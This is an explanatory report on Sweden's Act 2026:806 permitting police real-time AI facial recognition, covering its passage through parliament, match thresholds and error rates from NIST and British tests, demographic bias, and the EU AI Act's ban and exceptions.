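# Sweden's 2026 Law on Real-Time AI Facial Recognition by Police

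## What Sweden proposed and how it became law

Act 2026:806 (the Act) is a Swedish law that allows the police to use real-time AI facial recognition to look for a particular person through cameras in public places. It has been in force since 1 July 2026. Software compares the faces in live camera images, without significant delay, with stored images of the people the police want to find. The police may use it only when it is absolutely necessary to locate or identify a victim of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, a missing person who may be the victim of a crime, a person who poses an imminent risk of serious violence, or a suspect or convicted offender in a serious case. A prosecutor or a court must give permission, but in an emergency the police can start at once and apply within 24 hours.

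*Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (2026) has eighteen sections and runs to three pages in Svensk författningssamling, the official statute book. The law also covers other ways of recognising people at a distance, such as by voice or movement, though the government expected the police to use mainly facial recognition.

The Act lets two agencies use real-time facial recognition. The Police Authority (Polismyndigheten) is the national police force and does nearly all ordinary policing. The Security Service (Säkerhetspolisen, or Säpo) is a separate agency that works against espionage, terrorism and threats to the constitution. The Act applies to the Security Service only in the limited situations where it does law enforcement unrelated to national security, and does not cover the national security work that is its main purpose.

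### The violence behind the law

Gang violence had troubled Sweden for more than a decade when the government published its first draft. In 2023, the latest year with comparable statistics when Reuters reported on the bill, Sweden had by far the highest rate of deadly gun violence per head in the European Union (Ahlander, 2025, *Swedish government proposes bill to allow police to use AI face-recognition*). Gangland shootings had also killed 23 bystanders and wounded 30 over the previous three years, according to *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*, which Biometric Update published the week of the parliamentary vote in May 2026. Biometric Update is a trade publication, so the count is best taken as approximate.

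According to Ahlander, the violence overshadowed everything else in Swedish politics and helped bring a right-wing coalition to power in 2022 with the support of the far-right Sweden Democrats. That coalition, a minority government, wrote the law. Its Justice Minister, Gunnar Strömmer, argued that "the police must have access to effective tools" to push back gang crime.

Ministers mainly cited shootings and bombings among criminals. *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*, the report in which parliament's justice committee (Justitieutskottet) recommended the bill, gives the fullest parliamentary account of their reasoning. It contains no count of shootings, bombings or deaths, and no estimate of how many crimes the technology might prevent or solve. Its argument is about speed. The government said AI can do work on camera images in seconds that normally takes days or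 weeks, which would free up officers and give investigators more accurate material. It also said quick action could be decisive in stopping a planned crime, catching a fugitive or securing evidence.

Only part of that argument is about live images. The police save days or weeks when sorting through large amounts of material, and they can get much of that saving from retrospective facial recognition, which makes the same comparison afterwards on recorded images. Live use adds the chance to reach a person while they are still near the camera. That matters a good deal when someone is on the way to commit a murder or is about to leave the country, and much less when the police are building a case against a suspect whose location they already know.

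### Inquiry, memorandum and draft

Before sending a bill to parliament, Swedish governments usually appoint an inquiry, ask outsiders to comment on a draft, and have a panel of judges review the text. News reports described more than one of these steps as the government's proposal or bill, which is one reason older articles disagree about what the law would contain and when it would take effect.

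In December 2023 the government ordered an inquiry into wider powers for camera surveillance, including facial recognition. Kazimir Åberg, the head of the inquiry, presented its findings on 3 June 2024. The EU had just adopted its AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, which bans police from using the technology in public places but lets member states make exceptions by law. Åberg said Sweden should permit police use of the technology "to the extent that the EU's AI regulation allows".

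Åberg still wanted limits. AFP's *Sweden wants to let police use facial recognition technology* reports that police would be allowed to use it only for crimes that carry at least four years in prison, only with a judicial authority's approval, and only in specific investigations, never preventively. Strömmer welcomed the proposal and thought the inquiry had thoroughly weighed privacy against crime fighting. But the draft the government sent to the judges in November 2025 dropped the ban on preventive use and let police search for a person about to commit a serious crime, as does the Act.

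An inquiry can only make recommendations, and the first full draft of the law was a Justice Ministry memorandum, Ds 2025:7 (the ministry memorandum), which the government presented on 20 March 2025. Ahlander's headline calls this a bill, but the government had not yet submitted anything to parliament. At the time, the government hoped to have the law in place at the beginning of 2026.

A memorandum of this kind goes out for written comment to courts, public agencies and associations, a process called *remiss*. *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (Gräsberg, 2026) reports that the Swedish Bar Association, in its response, objected among other things to letting prosecutors decide on permits and to the absence of a public representative. A public representative is a lawyer who speaks for individuals' privacy when a court decides on certain kinds of secret surveillance. Civil Rights Defenders,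 a human rights organisation, criticised the ministry for not specifying which software the police would use, according to *Nu kopplas övervakningskamerorna till AI*, in the left-wing weekly Flamman.

The government kept its position on prosecutors and the public representative despite objections. Under the Act, prosecutors decide when the purpose is to prevent or detect crime or to enforce a sentence, and courts decide only when the police are investigating or prosecuting a crime. No public representative takes part in either case.

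On 27 November 2025 the government sent a revised draft to the Council on Legislation (Lagrådet), a panel of senior judges that reviews Swedish draft laws and whose opinions are not binding. That document, Regeringen's *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2025), has almost the same structure as the finished Act. The planned start date had by then slipped to 1 May 2026. On 28 November Strömmer presented the draft to the press with the Minister for Public Administration, Erik Slottner, and Martin Melin of the Liberals. Their slides, Justitiedepartementet's *Nytt verktyg till brottsbekämpningen* (2025), place it in what the government called its camera offensive. The previous part had taken effect in April 2025, when changes to the camera surveillance law gave the police more room to use cameras and let them read number plates automatically anywhere in the country.

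The judges were critical, and the government changed some of the text before sending it to parliament. One change concerns emergencies. Under the November draft, police who had started a search without a permit had to apply for one within 24 hours, but the draft had no rule for a search that ended before anyone had ruled on it. A short search could therefore have escaped review. Under the Act, the prosecutor or the court must still decide afterwards whether there were grounds for such a search, and if there were none, the police must delete the data.

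The government also tightened the wording on who may be searched for. The draft covered a person who "may be" a victim of kidnapping or trafficking, while the Act requires a suspicion that the person is one. For preventive searches, the government changed the draft's "serious crime against people's lives or safety" to a serious crime that endangers another person's life or physical safety. These changes make the law more precise but keep the basic design of November 2025.

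### Through parliament

The government must have submitted bill 2025/26:150 by March 2026, because opposition motions in reply to it date from that month. Ministers defended the bill in an opinion article the same month. In a passage quoted by Flamman, they wrote that they were "step by step" making it harder to be a criminal.

The bill contained nine laws, including the Act itself and amendments to fit the new method into the rules on secrecy, extradition, arrest warrants and legal cooperation with other countries. Under the November draft, for example, Swedish police could use the technology in an extradition case to find a person who is under a detention order but whom they have not yet caught. Another of the nine laws amends the Act at a later date. In the draft, it added a duty to register the facial recognition system in an EU database, starting on a date the government would choose.

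Members of parliament can respond to a bill with motions, and a committee reviews both and recommends how the chamber should vote. Three parties filed motions on this bill, making nine demands in total. In *med anledning av prop. 2025/26:150 Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning*, Liljeberg asked parliament on behalf of the Centre Party to reject the bill, citing the Council on Legislation's view that the bill went considerably further than its purpose required. The Left Party and the Greens accepted that there would be a law and asked for a stricter one.

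The justice committee finished its report on 21 May 2026 and backed the bill in full. Seventeen members took part, from all eight parties in parliament, and fourteen of them had no reservation, the formal statement in which a member dissents from the majority. Those fourteen included the five Social Democrats, who belonged to the largest opposition party. Only the Centre Party, the Left Party and the Greens entered reservations, four in all:

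| Reservation | Parties | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| The bill as a whole | Centre | Reject it |
| Permits, notification and privacy | Left, Greens | Courts to decide on every permit, with public representatives and a right of appeal; a duty to inform people after preventive searches too |
| Proportionality and suspicion | Greens | Clearer rules for weighing the intrusion; probable cause as the level of suspicion, not the lower "reasonable suspicion" |
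| Time limit and evaluation | Left, Greens | A law that expires, after five years for example, with an evaluation before parliament makes it permanent |

The Centre Party's reservation was the only one that could have stopped the law. In the other three, the Left and the Greens asked parliament to make a formal request to the government (a *tillkännagivande*). These requests would not have changed the text of the Act, so a party could support them and still vote for the bill. The Committee on Justice (Justitieutskottet) rejected all of these requests. On the time limit, it said the government's existing plan to follow up the law's effects, starting about three years after it took effect, was enough.

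The chamber approved the bill a few days later. The announcement from parliament (Riksdagen), *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*, is dated 26 May 2026 and does not include a vote count. Flamman reported that every party except the Centre voted in favour, and that the Left and the Greens did not oppose the technology as such.

The Centre Party supported other police technology. In its motion, it listed the tougher crime laws it had backed, including one on the use of biometrics, and suggested that the police use AI to search recorded images instead of identifying people in real time. Liljeberg, the party's spokesperson on legal policy, told Flamman that it welcomed more cameras and new technology but opposed this bill. The dispute in parliament was therefore narrow, since no party defended leaving the police without facial recognition and seven of the eight accepted its real-time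 use.

### From the statute book to the street

The government issued the Act on 28 May and published it in the statute book on 2 June, steps required before a law passed by parliament can bind anyone. The Act took effect on 1 July, six months later than ministers had first planned.

The police were not ready three weeks before that day. In June, Flamman asked the police how they would protect privacy, whether they would buy a new system and who would supply it. The police replied that it was too early to answer because their development unit, lawyers and IT staff were still working out the details. In August the police in southern Sweden said they would start using the technology in Malmö in the autumn.

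Sweden held an election on 13 September 2026. The Social Democrats finished as the largest party, and Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson resigned four days later. Attempts to form a new government had stalled by early November, when Civicus Monitor published *UN experts, watchdogs warn of eroding rights in Sweden*. The coalition that wrote the Act may therefore not oversee its first years or carry out the promised follow-up. Repeal looks unlikely because the Social Democrats also voted for the Act, but a government that depends on the Left or the Greens would have more reason to take up the changes those parties asked for in May.

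## How real-time facial recognition works and how often it errs

Parliament decided whom the police may look for, but whether officers stop the right person depends on the software, the camera and the photograph they start with.

### From camera frame to police stop

Before the police search for someone, software turns a photograph of that person into a face template, a list of numbers that represents the face. The template goes on the watchlist, the set of templates the system looks for.

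A woman walks past the camera. The software finds her face in the image, lines it up in a standard position and computes a template from it. It then scores how similar her template is to the one on the watchlist and raises an alert if the score reaches the match threshold. Grother (2026) describes this sequence in *Face Recognition*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests such software from around the world. The paper notes that the system's owner sets the threshold as a matter of policy.

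Developers train the software on very large collections of photographs. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, they show a neural network pairs of pictures and adjust tens of millions of numbers inside it so that its score rises when both pictures show the same person and falls when they show two people. The score is useful for ranking, but NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* states that it is not a probability and that each supplier uses its own scale. A threshold of 60 in one product therefore has no fixed meaning in another, or even in the next version of the same product.

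The woman's score is far below the threshold, so the system sends no alert, but it has still computed a template of her face. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*, which covers a trial in the district of Croydon, reports that London police delete the pictures of people who do not match. An ordinary recording from the same camera can outlast the template.

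The Swedish government argued that the technology collects no new information, because the camera images are available anyway. The parliamentary Committee on Justice (Justitieutskottet) repeats this argument in its report, but also acknowledges that the system must process data about a potentially large number of people to find one. The argument holds for the images but is weaker for the templates, which don't exist until the software creates them.

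Suppose a man who resembles the target walks past and the system raises an alert. An officer compares the camera image with the stored photograph and decides whether to approach him. This check is a limited safeguard because software is far better than people at comparing the faces of strangers, according to Grother, especially when the person comparing them is tired, untrained, short of time or looking at members of an unfamiliar group. People can do better at ruling out a match, for example by spotting a small feature that appears in only one picture. But the software's mistakes tend to involve faces that are hard to tell apart, so the officer may well make the same mistake, as the Federation of American Scientists points out.

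On the street, an officer can also ask for a name and identity papers, which should clear up most errors quickly, though only after the police have stopped an innocent person. The worst known cases come from retrospective facial recognition, where the police had a picture but no person in front of them. The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail after the police searched with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. They had no other evidence to support the match.

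### Choosing the match threshold

The system can raise a false alert for someone who is not on the watchlist, or it can miss a target who walks past. A higher threshold reduces false alerts but increases misses. Only better software or better pictures can reduce both kinds of error.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measures the trade-off between hits and false alerts in one product. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used video from five police operations in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. During these operations, 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras, walked past the cameras almost 4,000 times among crowds of roughly 130,000 people. The laboratory counted hits by running the video against a watchlist of the volunteers' photographs and about 180,000 police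 custody pictures. It then removed the volunteers' photographs and ran the video again to count false alerts.

| Match threshold | Targets found | False alerts in the test | Expected false alert rate with 18,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 830 people |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | below 1 in 20,000 |

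Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 removed nearly all the false alerts but lowered the share of targets found by about seven percentage points. Some police operations have used a threshold of 55. At that setting, with a watchlist of 18,000, this software produces well below one false alert per 1,000 people, the limit that British police guidance suggests.

These are good results, but the test conditions were favourable. The laboratory photographed the volunteers for the watchlist on the day of the walk, without glasses and in even light. It asked them not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, and every day of filming was bright and sunny. A fugitive has no reason to cooperate, and the police may have only an old picture. The 89% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to the rate Swedish police should expect.

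The National Physical Laboratory (2023) first used the same footage to test software from the Japanese company NEC for the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, and South Wales Police. Computer Weekly reported that, at the recommended threshold, NEC's software falsely matched about one person in 6,000 when using a watchlist of 10,000. It found 89% of targets, according to a police statement that Sims reproduced in the magazine Security Matters. Corsight's software achieved nearly the same rates on this footage with a longer watchlist.

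### Poor light, bad angles and old photographs

Detection rates varied by place and day even in good weather, and conditions would be harder on a Swedish winter afternoon. At threshold 55, Corsight's software found 93% of the volunteers at Piccadilly Circus on one day and 84% in Oxford Street on another. Some of that gap is because the mix of volunteers differed between the days.

Grother describes a "capture envelope", the range of conditions within which face recognition works. Pictures fall outside it when the light is bad, the face is blurred or partly covered, the head is turned or the image has too few pixels. Software misses more people in such pictures, and it can also produce more false matches. Grother shows an image of only 32 by 24 pixels that gets a high similarity score against a picture of someone else. Both kinds of error rise as a head turns away from the camera. The police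 therefore cannot assume that a bad camera will only cause missed matches.

Old photographs mainly cause misses, because a face changes and the similarity score falls. The problem is worst for the young. Searches with a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the stored photograph was taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. The software worked best on people aged 30 to 60. Other algorithms did much better, so buyers have good reason to compare them. Close relatives can instead cause false matches, because identical twins score as one person and siblings can also come close.

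Modern software tolerates far greater differences between pictures than older products did. Grother placed a 2004 self-portrait among pictures of 12 million other people and tested whether ten algorithms could find it. They ranked it first, with a high score, even when the search picture was a full profile from 2014. NIST's results for this kind of search among still photographs change often. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced that it had performed best in the latest round. This is the company's own account, and searching still pictures is easier than spotting a person in a moving crowd.

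NIST's newest results on video are more relevant to the Act. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared 31 algorithms from 11 developers with the best of 2015, using the same footage of people on the move. In a concourse with ten professional cameras and a watchlist of 48,000, the best miss rate fell from 35% to 5%. In a public space with a mixture of professional and older cameras and a watchlist of 4,800, it fell from 26% to 1%. NIST set the threshold so that each test produced ten false alerts, or about one for every five hours of footage in the concourse and one an hour in the public space.

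These are the winners' scores, from scenes with only 50 and 80 actors. In news footage of celebrities, where heads often turn far from the camera and the stored pictures were also taken in uncontrolled conditions, the best algorithm still missed 20%. With long lenses and cooperative subjects, recognition was possible at 300 metres, but accuracy dropped sharply at 650 metres and beyond.

### Why the length of the watchlist matters

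The system compares every passer-by with every person on the watchlist, and each comparison can produce an error. The false match rate, *f*, is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly treats as a match. With *N* people on the watchlist, the probability that a passer-by who is not on the list sets off an alert is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, which is close to *N* × *f* when *N* × *f* is small. NIST uses this model and notes that most search algorithms work this way, though a significant minority do not.

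Suppose 50,000 people pass through a busy place each day and the software has a false match rate of one in a million. That rate is the standard setting in NIST's tests of one face against another, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. With one wanted person, the software makes 50,000 comparisons a day and produces one false alert every 20 days on average. With 20 wanted people there is about one false alert a day, and with 10,000 there are about 500.

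The share of alerts that are correct depends on how often the target passes the camera, as well as on the software's accuracy. If the single target passes one day in ten and the system identifies him 90% of the time, it produces 0.09 correct alerts a day and 0.05 false ones, so about 64% of alerts are correct. If he passes only one day in a hundred, the share falls to 15%. If he has left the country, every alert is false.

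The share of correct alerts stays at 64% if the police lengthen the list with targets who are just as likely to pass. Twenty targets who each pass one day in ten produce twenty times as many alerts as one such target, both correct and false. The share falls when the police add people who have no particular reason to be in the area. If each of 10,000 people passes one day in a thousand, the system produces nine correct alerts a day and 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% of alerts are correct.

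A Swedish permit limits false alerts by naming only one person. The police must justify each addition to the watchlist, and according to Justitieutskottet there must be circumstances showing that the search can move the case forward. Both requirements favour short lists of people who may really be nearby. However, several permits could cover the same cameras, and twenty permits at one station would produce as many false alerts as a single list of twenty.

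One false match per million comparisons is also a pessimistic estimate for good software in good conditions. In the British test, Corsight's false alert rate at threshold 55 was 0.17% with 180,000 pictures, which implies roughly one false match per 100 million comparisons. At that rate, a search for one person among 50,000 daily passers-by would produce a false alert about once in six years. The test produced only seven false alerts, too few for a precise estimate, and poor pictures would raise the rate. Still, if Swedish police search for only one or a few people at a time and buy software this accurate, false alerts should be rare.

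Lowering the threshold also adds fewer false alerts when the list is short. At a threshold of 45, the same calculation gives one false alert in about 300 days, and the system finds 94% of targets instead of 89%. Most people would accept the extra false alerts when a kidnapped child's life is at stake.

### What British police have counted

London has the longest run of operational figures. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and recorded ten false alerts, or 0.0003% of faces scanned, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests for the same period. If each arrest followed an alert, at most about 1% of all alerts were false.

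The Metropolitan Police's scan and arrest totals have kept growing. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports more than 3.5 million faces scanned and 1,010 arrests in 2025, or about three arrests per 10,000 faces. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports more than 2,100 arrests in total, and 12 false alerts from more than three million faces scanned over the previous year.

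Smaller operations have had very different results. Croydon's six-month trial used cameras on lampposts and similar fixtures. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports the figures for Sussex, in southern England. The figures for the British Transport Police, which polices the railways, come from *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology.

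| Operation | Faces scanned | False alerts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 arrests |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 173 arrests |
| Sussex | 180,000 | 0 | 61 correct alerts |
| London railway stations | over 330,000 | 1 | no correct alerts |

The problem in the worked example occurred in the railway trial. The trial's false alert rate was about the same as London's overall, but no wanted person set off an alert, so the only alert was false. A search for a single fugitive could easily have the same result.

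London's false alert rate is much lower than the laboratory's test results would imply for a long watchlist. A higher threshold or shorter watchlists might explain the difference. The figures do not include missed matches, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past without setting off an alert.

Arrest counts are weaker evidence still. An arrest shows that the police found someone they wanted, but not whether or how soon they would have found that person by ordinary means. It does not show guilt either. By October 2025, the police had charged or cautioned more than 1,000 of the first 1,400 or so people arrested in London. The number of arrests also depends heavily on whom the police put on the list. In Croydon, 37 of the 173 arrests were for breaches of court-imposed conditions, according to UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*. Such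 a breach would not by itself bring anyone within the Swedish Act.

The Metropolitan Police also reported that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier. Without a similar area that had no cameras for comparison, we cannot know how much of the fall came from facial recognition, because extra officers on the street or a wider fall in crime could also have contributed. The British figures are good evidence that live alerts can be accurate and lead to many arrests, but they do not show how much serious crime the technology could prevent in Sweden.

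### Sex, ethnicity and objectivity

The Swedish government's claim that AI gives investigators more accurate material is plausible on average, given how badly people compare strangers' faces. But different groups can face very different risks of a false alert, so the software is not necessarily objective, even though it does not get tired and applies the same threshold to everybody.

In the National Physical Laboratory's test of Corsight, the differences were small for correct matches but large for false ones. The false alert rates below are for the full watchlist of about 180,000 pictures and would be much lower with a shorter list.

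| Group | Targets found, threshold 55 | False alerts, threshold 55 | False alerts, threshold 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 88.4% | 0.25% | 4.31% |
| Men | 90.3% | 0.10% | 1.52% |
| White | 87.6% | 0.00% | 0.30% |
| Asian | 90.7% | 0.10% | 3.27% |
| Black | 90.8% | 0.54% | 6.98% |
| Black women | 87.8% | 0.83% | 10.24% |

At threshold 40, Black volunteers set off false alerts about 23 times as often as white volunteers, and the differences by sex, age and ethnicity were all statistically significant. At 55 the differences were not significant, and the laboratory considered the software equitable at that setting, but only three volunteers had any false alerts, too few to reveal a difference even if one exists. The test does show that a high threshold makes false alerts rare for everyone, which reduces the number of people any remaining bias can harm.

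The NEC software that the laboratory tested for the London police had a similar weakness. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition* reports that Tony Mansfield, the laboratory's principal research scientist, told members of parliament that at low thresholds the system "starts showing a bias against Black males and females combined". Mansfield believed that the police did not use such settings. The laboratory found an even wider gap in retrospective searches of Britain's Police National Database. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives false positive rates of 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people.

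The size of the gap depends on the algorithm. In examples from NIST's tests, one algorithm gave false alerts for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women, while with another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Some of the difference arises because the database that NIST searches contains more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which creates more chances of a false match. But group size cannot fully explain the gap, because West African women were the smallest group in the database, yet in another example their rate was 19 times that of Eastern European women.

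Misses depend strongly on image quality, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, so better cameras and lighting can help reduce them.

London's operational figures raise the same concern. Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. The Metropolitan Police called the sample very small and said that any imbalances were not statistically significant. Statistical significance here depends on what share of the people at risk of a false alert were Black. If half were, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance about one time in 18, and if a third were, about one time in 300. Before anyone could dismiss the pattern as chance, the force would need to show the racial makeup of the people who passed its cameras and of those on its watchlists.

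False matches happen mostly between people of the same sex and similar age and origin, so when a Swedish watchlist has only one person on it, the risk falls mostly on people who share those traits with that person. Grother gives figures for an algorithm from the company Innovatrics, tested on photographs of men aged 20 to 35. With the same threshold for everyone, it wrongly matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two men born in Ghana about once in 1,550. For a man born in Poland and a man born in Ghana, the rate was no more than about one in a million.

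These rates come from a much looser setting than a live police system should use, but the pattern matters. When the police look for a young man of West African origin, the passers-by most likely to set off a false alert are other young men of West African origin, while a white pensioner runs almost no risk. If the police repeatedly search for people from the same few groups, the false alerts will keep falling on those groups, even if the algorithm is equally accurate for all of them.

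People also decide where the cameras go. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020, mainly in neighbourhoods where most residents were not white, to spot suspected shoplifters. Staff confronted customers because of false matches and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federation of American Scientists blames the choice of stores, poor photographs and a lack of training as well as the software.

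Swedish police can do a good deal to reduce differences in error rates between groups by testing their software on the groups they expect to scan and by keeping the match threshold high. The British tests found the largest differences at lower thresholds, which can seem acceptable with a short watchlist because the total number of false alerts stays small.

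## The EU ban and the exception it leaves open

EU lawmakers cited unequal error rates as one reason for restricting the technology. In the preamble to the AI Act, they also warned that live identification affects the private life of a large part of the population, can make people feel constantly watched and may discourage them from demonstrating. Police act on live alerts immediately, so they have little chance to check or correct them first.

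Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, unless a member state makes an exception for one or more of three aims. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The fullest explanation is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (4 February 2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

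### What the ban covers

Remote biometric identification means recognising people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces, voices, gait or other features with a database. The ban applies to a ceiling camera in a metro station, even if signs tell passengers it is there. An automatic passport gate falls outside the ban because travellers step up to the camera on purpose and the gate only checks that their face matches their passport.

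"Real-time" means without significant delay, but the AI Act sets no limit in minutes. The European Commission considers a delay significant at least when the person has probably left the place where they were filmed. Scanning everyone who enters a concert is real-time use. Searching the recording afterwards because someone committed a crime at the concert is retrospective use, which the AI Act regulates but does not ban. The same cameras and software can often do both. Lawmakers included short delays in the definition so that the police could not avoid the ban by waiting a few moments before running the search.

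A place is publicly accessible if an undetermined number of people can enter it, even if it is privately owned or visitors need a ticket. Shops, stadiums, trains, parks and hospitals normally count. Prisons, border checkpoints, workplaces with entry controls and the internet do not. At an airport, the ban covers the common areas but not passport control.

The ban covers use, not sale or installation. The police may install cameras capable of facial recognition, but they need a legal basis and a permit to search for someone with them. The ban also does not cover private companies acting on their own behalf. A shopping centre that uses facial recognition to look for shoplifters does not break Article 5(1)(h) unless it does so for the police, although data protection law may still prohibit this.

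### The three permitted aims

A member state may allow real-time use where it is strictly necessary for one of these aims:

1. to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
2. to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable
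3. to locate or identify a person suspected or convicted of a serious crime, in order to investigate, prosecute or carry out the sentence.

Article 5(1)(h) applies only to law enforcement, which narrows the first aim. If a confused elderly man disappears and nobody suspects a crime, the search for him may fall under general data protection law instead. Sweden's Act covers missing people only if the police suspect they are victims of crime.

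Under the second aim, the threat must be concrete and one that could become real at any moment. In the European Commission's example, a former student plans a deadly attack on his old university, and the police know the target and the weapons and have information that the attack is imminent. The test for terrorism is looser. An attack need only be foreseeable, but the police must still have concrete grounds to expect one. A threat to a power station or water supply can also qualify if losing it would endanger lives.

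For the third aim, the crime must be listed in Annex II and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison in the country concerned. The person's likely sentence does not matter. Annex II contains 16 types of crime, including terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, arms trafficking and organised or armed robbery, but also environmental crime and sabotage. Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, points out that countries may define these crimes differently, so the same act could justify a search in one member state and not in another.

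The Commission describes a case in which witnesses have seen a burglar several times and the police want to use real-time facial recognition to search one neighbourhood for one weekend. The search is illegal despite these limits because burglary is not on the list.

Under the guidelines, a person is a suspect only if there are serious grounds to believe they are guilty and there is already sufficient evidence of their involvement. That seems to be a higher standard than the reasonable suspicion Sweden's Act requires.

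### Searching for a particular person

Under Article 5(2), the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". The European Commission gives the example of a city festival. The police may not scan everyone at the entrances against a general list of wanted people, even if many on the list are wanted for drug trafficking. They may search for one trafficker if they have his photograph and reason to believe he will be there.

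On this reading, it would be illegal in the EU to use live facial recognition as London's police do, with long watchlists and no particular person in mind. Swedish police will have far fewer people to find, which also limits what can be learned about Sweden from London's arrest figures.

If the police learn that a terrorist group plans an attack at a certain time and place, but not which member will carry it out, the Commission would let them search for all the known members. This stretches the idea of a targeted individual, and the longer watchlist produces more false alerts.

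Two of the Commission's other examples raise doubts. In one, a man runs around a park with a knife, shouting extremist slogans, and the police use facial recognition to find him. This works only if they already have a picture of him, and officers in the park might well spot him first.

The other is the burglary case, in which the police have no photograph of the burglar. They make a composite picture from witnesses' descriptions and put several people who resemble it on the watchlist. The Commission rejects the search because burglary is not in Annex II, but it does not object to putting lookalikes on the watchlist, so it is unclear whether the police could use the same method to look for a murderer. They should not, because most or all of the people on such a watchlist would be innocent, and even a correct match would probably lead officers to the wrong person.

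The police must also weigh the harm that could result from not using the system against its effects on everyone it scans, and consider less intrusive methods. They must limit how long each search lasts and the area it covers, which should not normally be a whole city.

Before using a system, the police must assess its impact on fundamental rights and register the system in a non-public section of an EU database. In urgent cases, they may register it afterwards. The impact assessment covers the system in general, including its accuracy, the people it may affect and how those people can complain. The details of each search go in the permit application.

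### Permits and emergencies

Article 5(3) requires the police to get a permit for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The police must give reasons for their request, and the court or authority must be satisfied, from objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate.

The AI Act does not define independence. The European Commission refers to *HK v Prokuratuur*, a 2021 case in which the Court of Justice held that a public prosecutor involved in the investigation was not independent enough to authorise access to data. The Commission believes similar reasoning may apply to facial recognition, including when prosecutors supervise the police work in question. This is the main legal doubt about Sweden's decision to let prosecutors grant some permits.

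In an emergency, the police may start without a permit but must apply for one within 24 hours. The preamble limits this to situations where getting a permit first is effectively and objectively impossible. According to the Commission, the 24 hours start with the system's first comparison, and the police should hand over the system's logs so that the court or authority can check the time.

If the request is refused, the police must stop the search at once and delete all data and results. This includes the templates of passers-by and, if the police made it only for that search, the watchlist. If the police challenge the refusal, a trustee may keep the data until there is a final decision, and the police normally cannot access it during that time.

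Even when the police have a permit, Article 5(3) forbids any decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person and is based solely on the system's output. The Commission gives the example of arresting and imprisoning someone without further checks, such as whether the person was somewhere else at the time. Evidence from another source is a much better check than an officer's agreement with the software.

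### Notification and annual reports

After each use, the police must notify the national data protection authority and the national market surveillance authority, which checks that AI systems follow the AI Act. The notification can leave out operational details that could harm an investigation. The two authorities report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes an annual report for the whole EU.

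The national reports must include the number of permit decisions and their outcomes, which will show how often the police ask for permits and how often they are refused. But Article 5 does not expressly require figures on how many faces the police scanned, how many alerts were false or how many searches found the right person, so the reports may not show whether the technology works.

### New dates for high-risk systems

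Where a country permits real-time use, the system must still meet the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on accuracy, logging and human oversight. The rules also require at least two trained people to separately confirm an identification before the police act on it, unless EU or national law treats this as disproportionate.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The dates are now:

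| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Ban on real-time police use and the conditions for exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk systems listed by use in Annex III, including remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems that are products, or parts of products, under the EU safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

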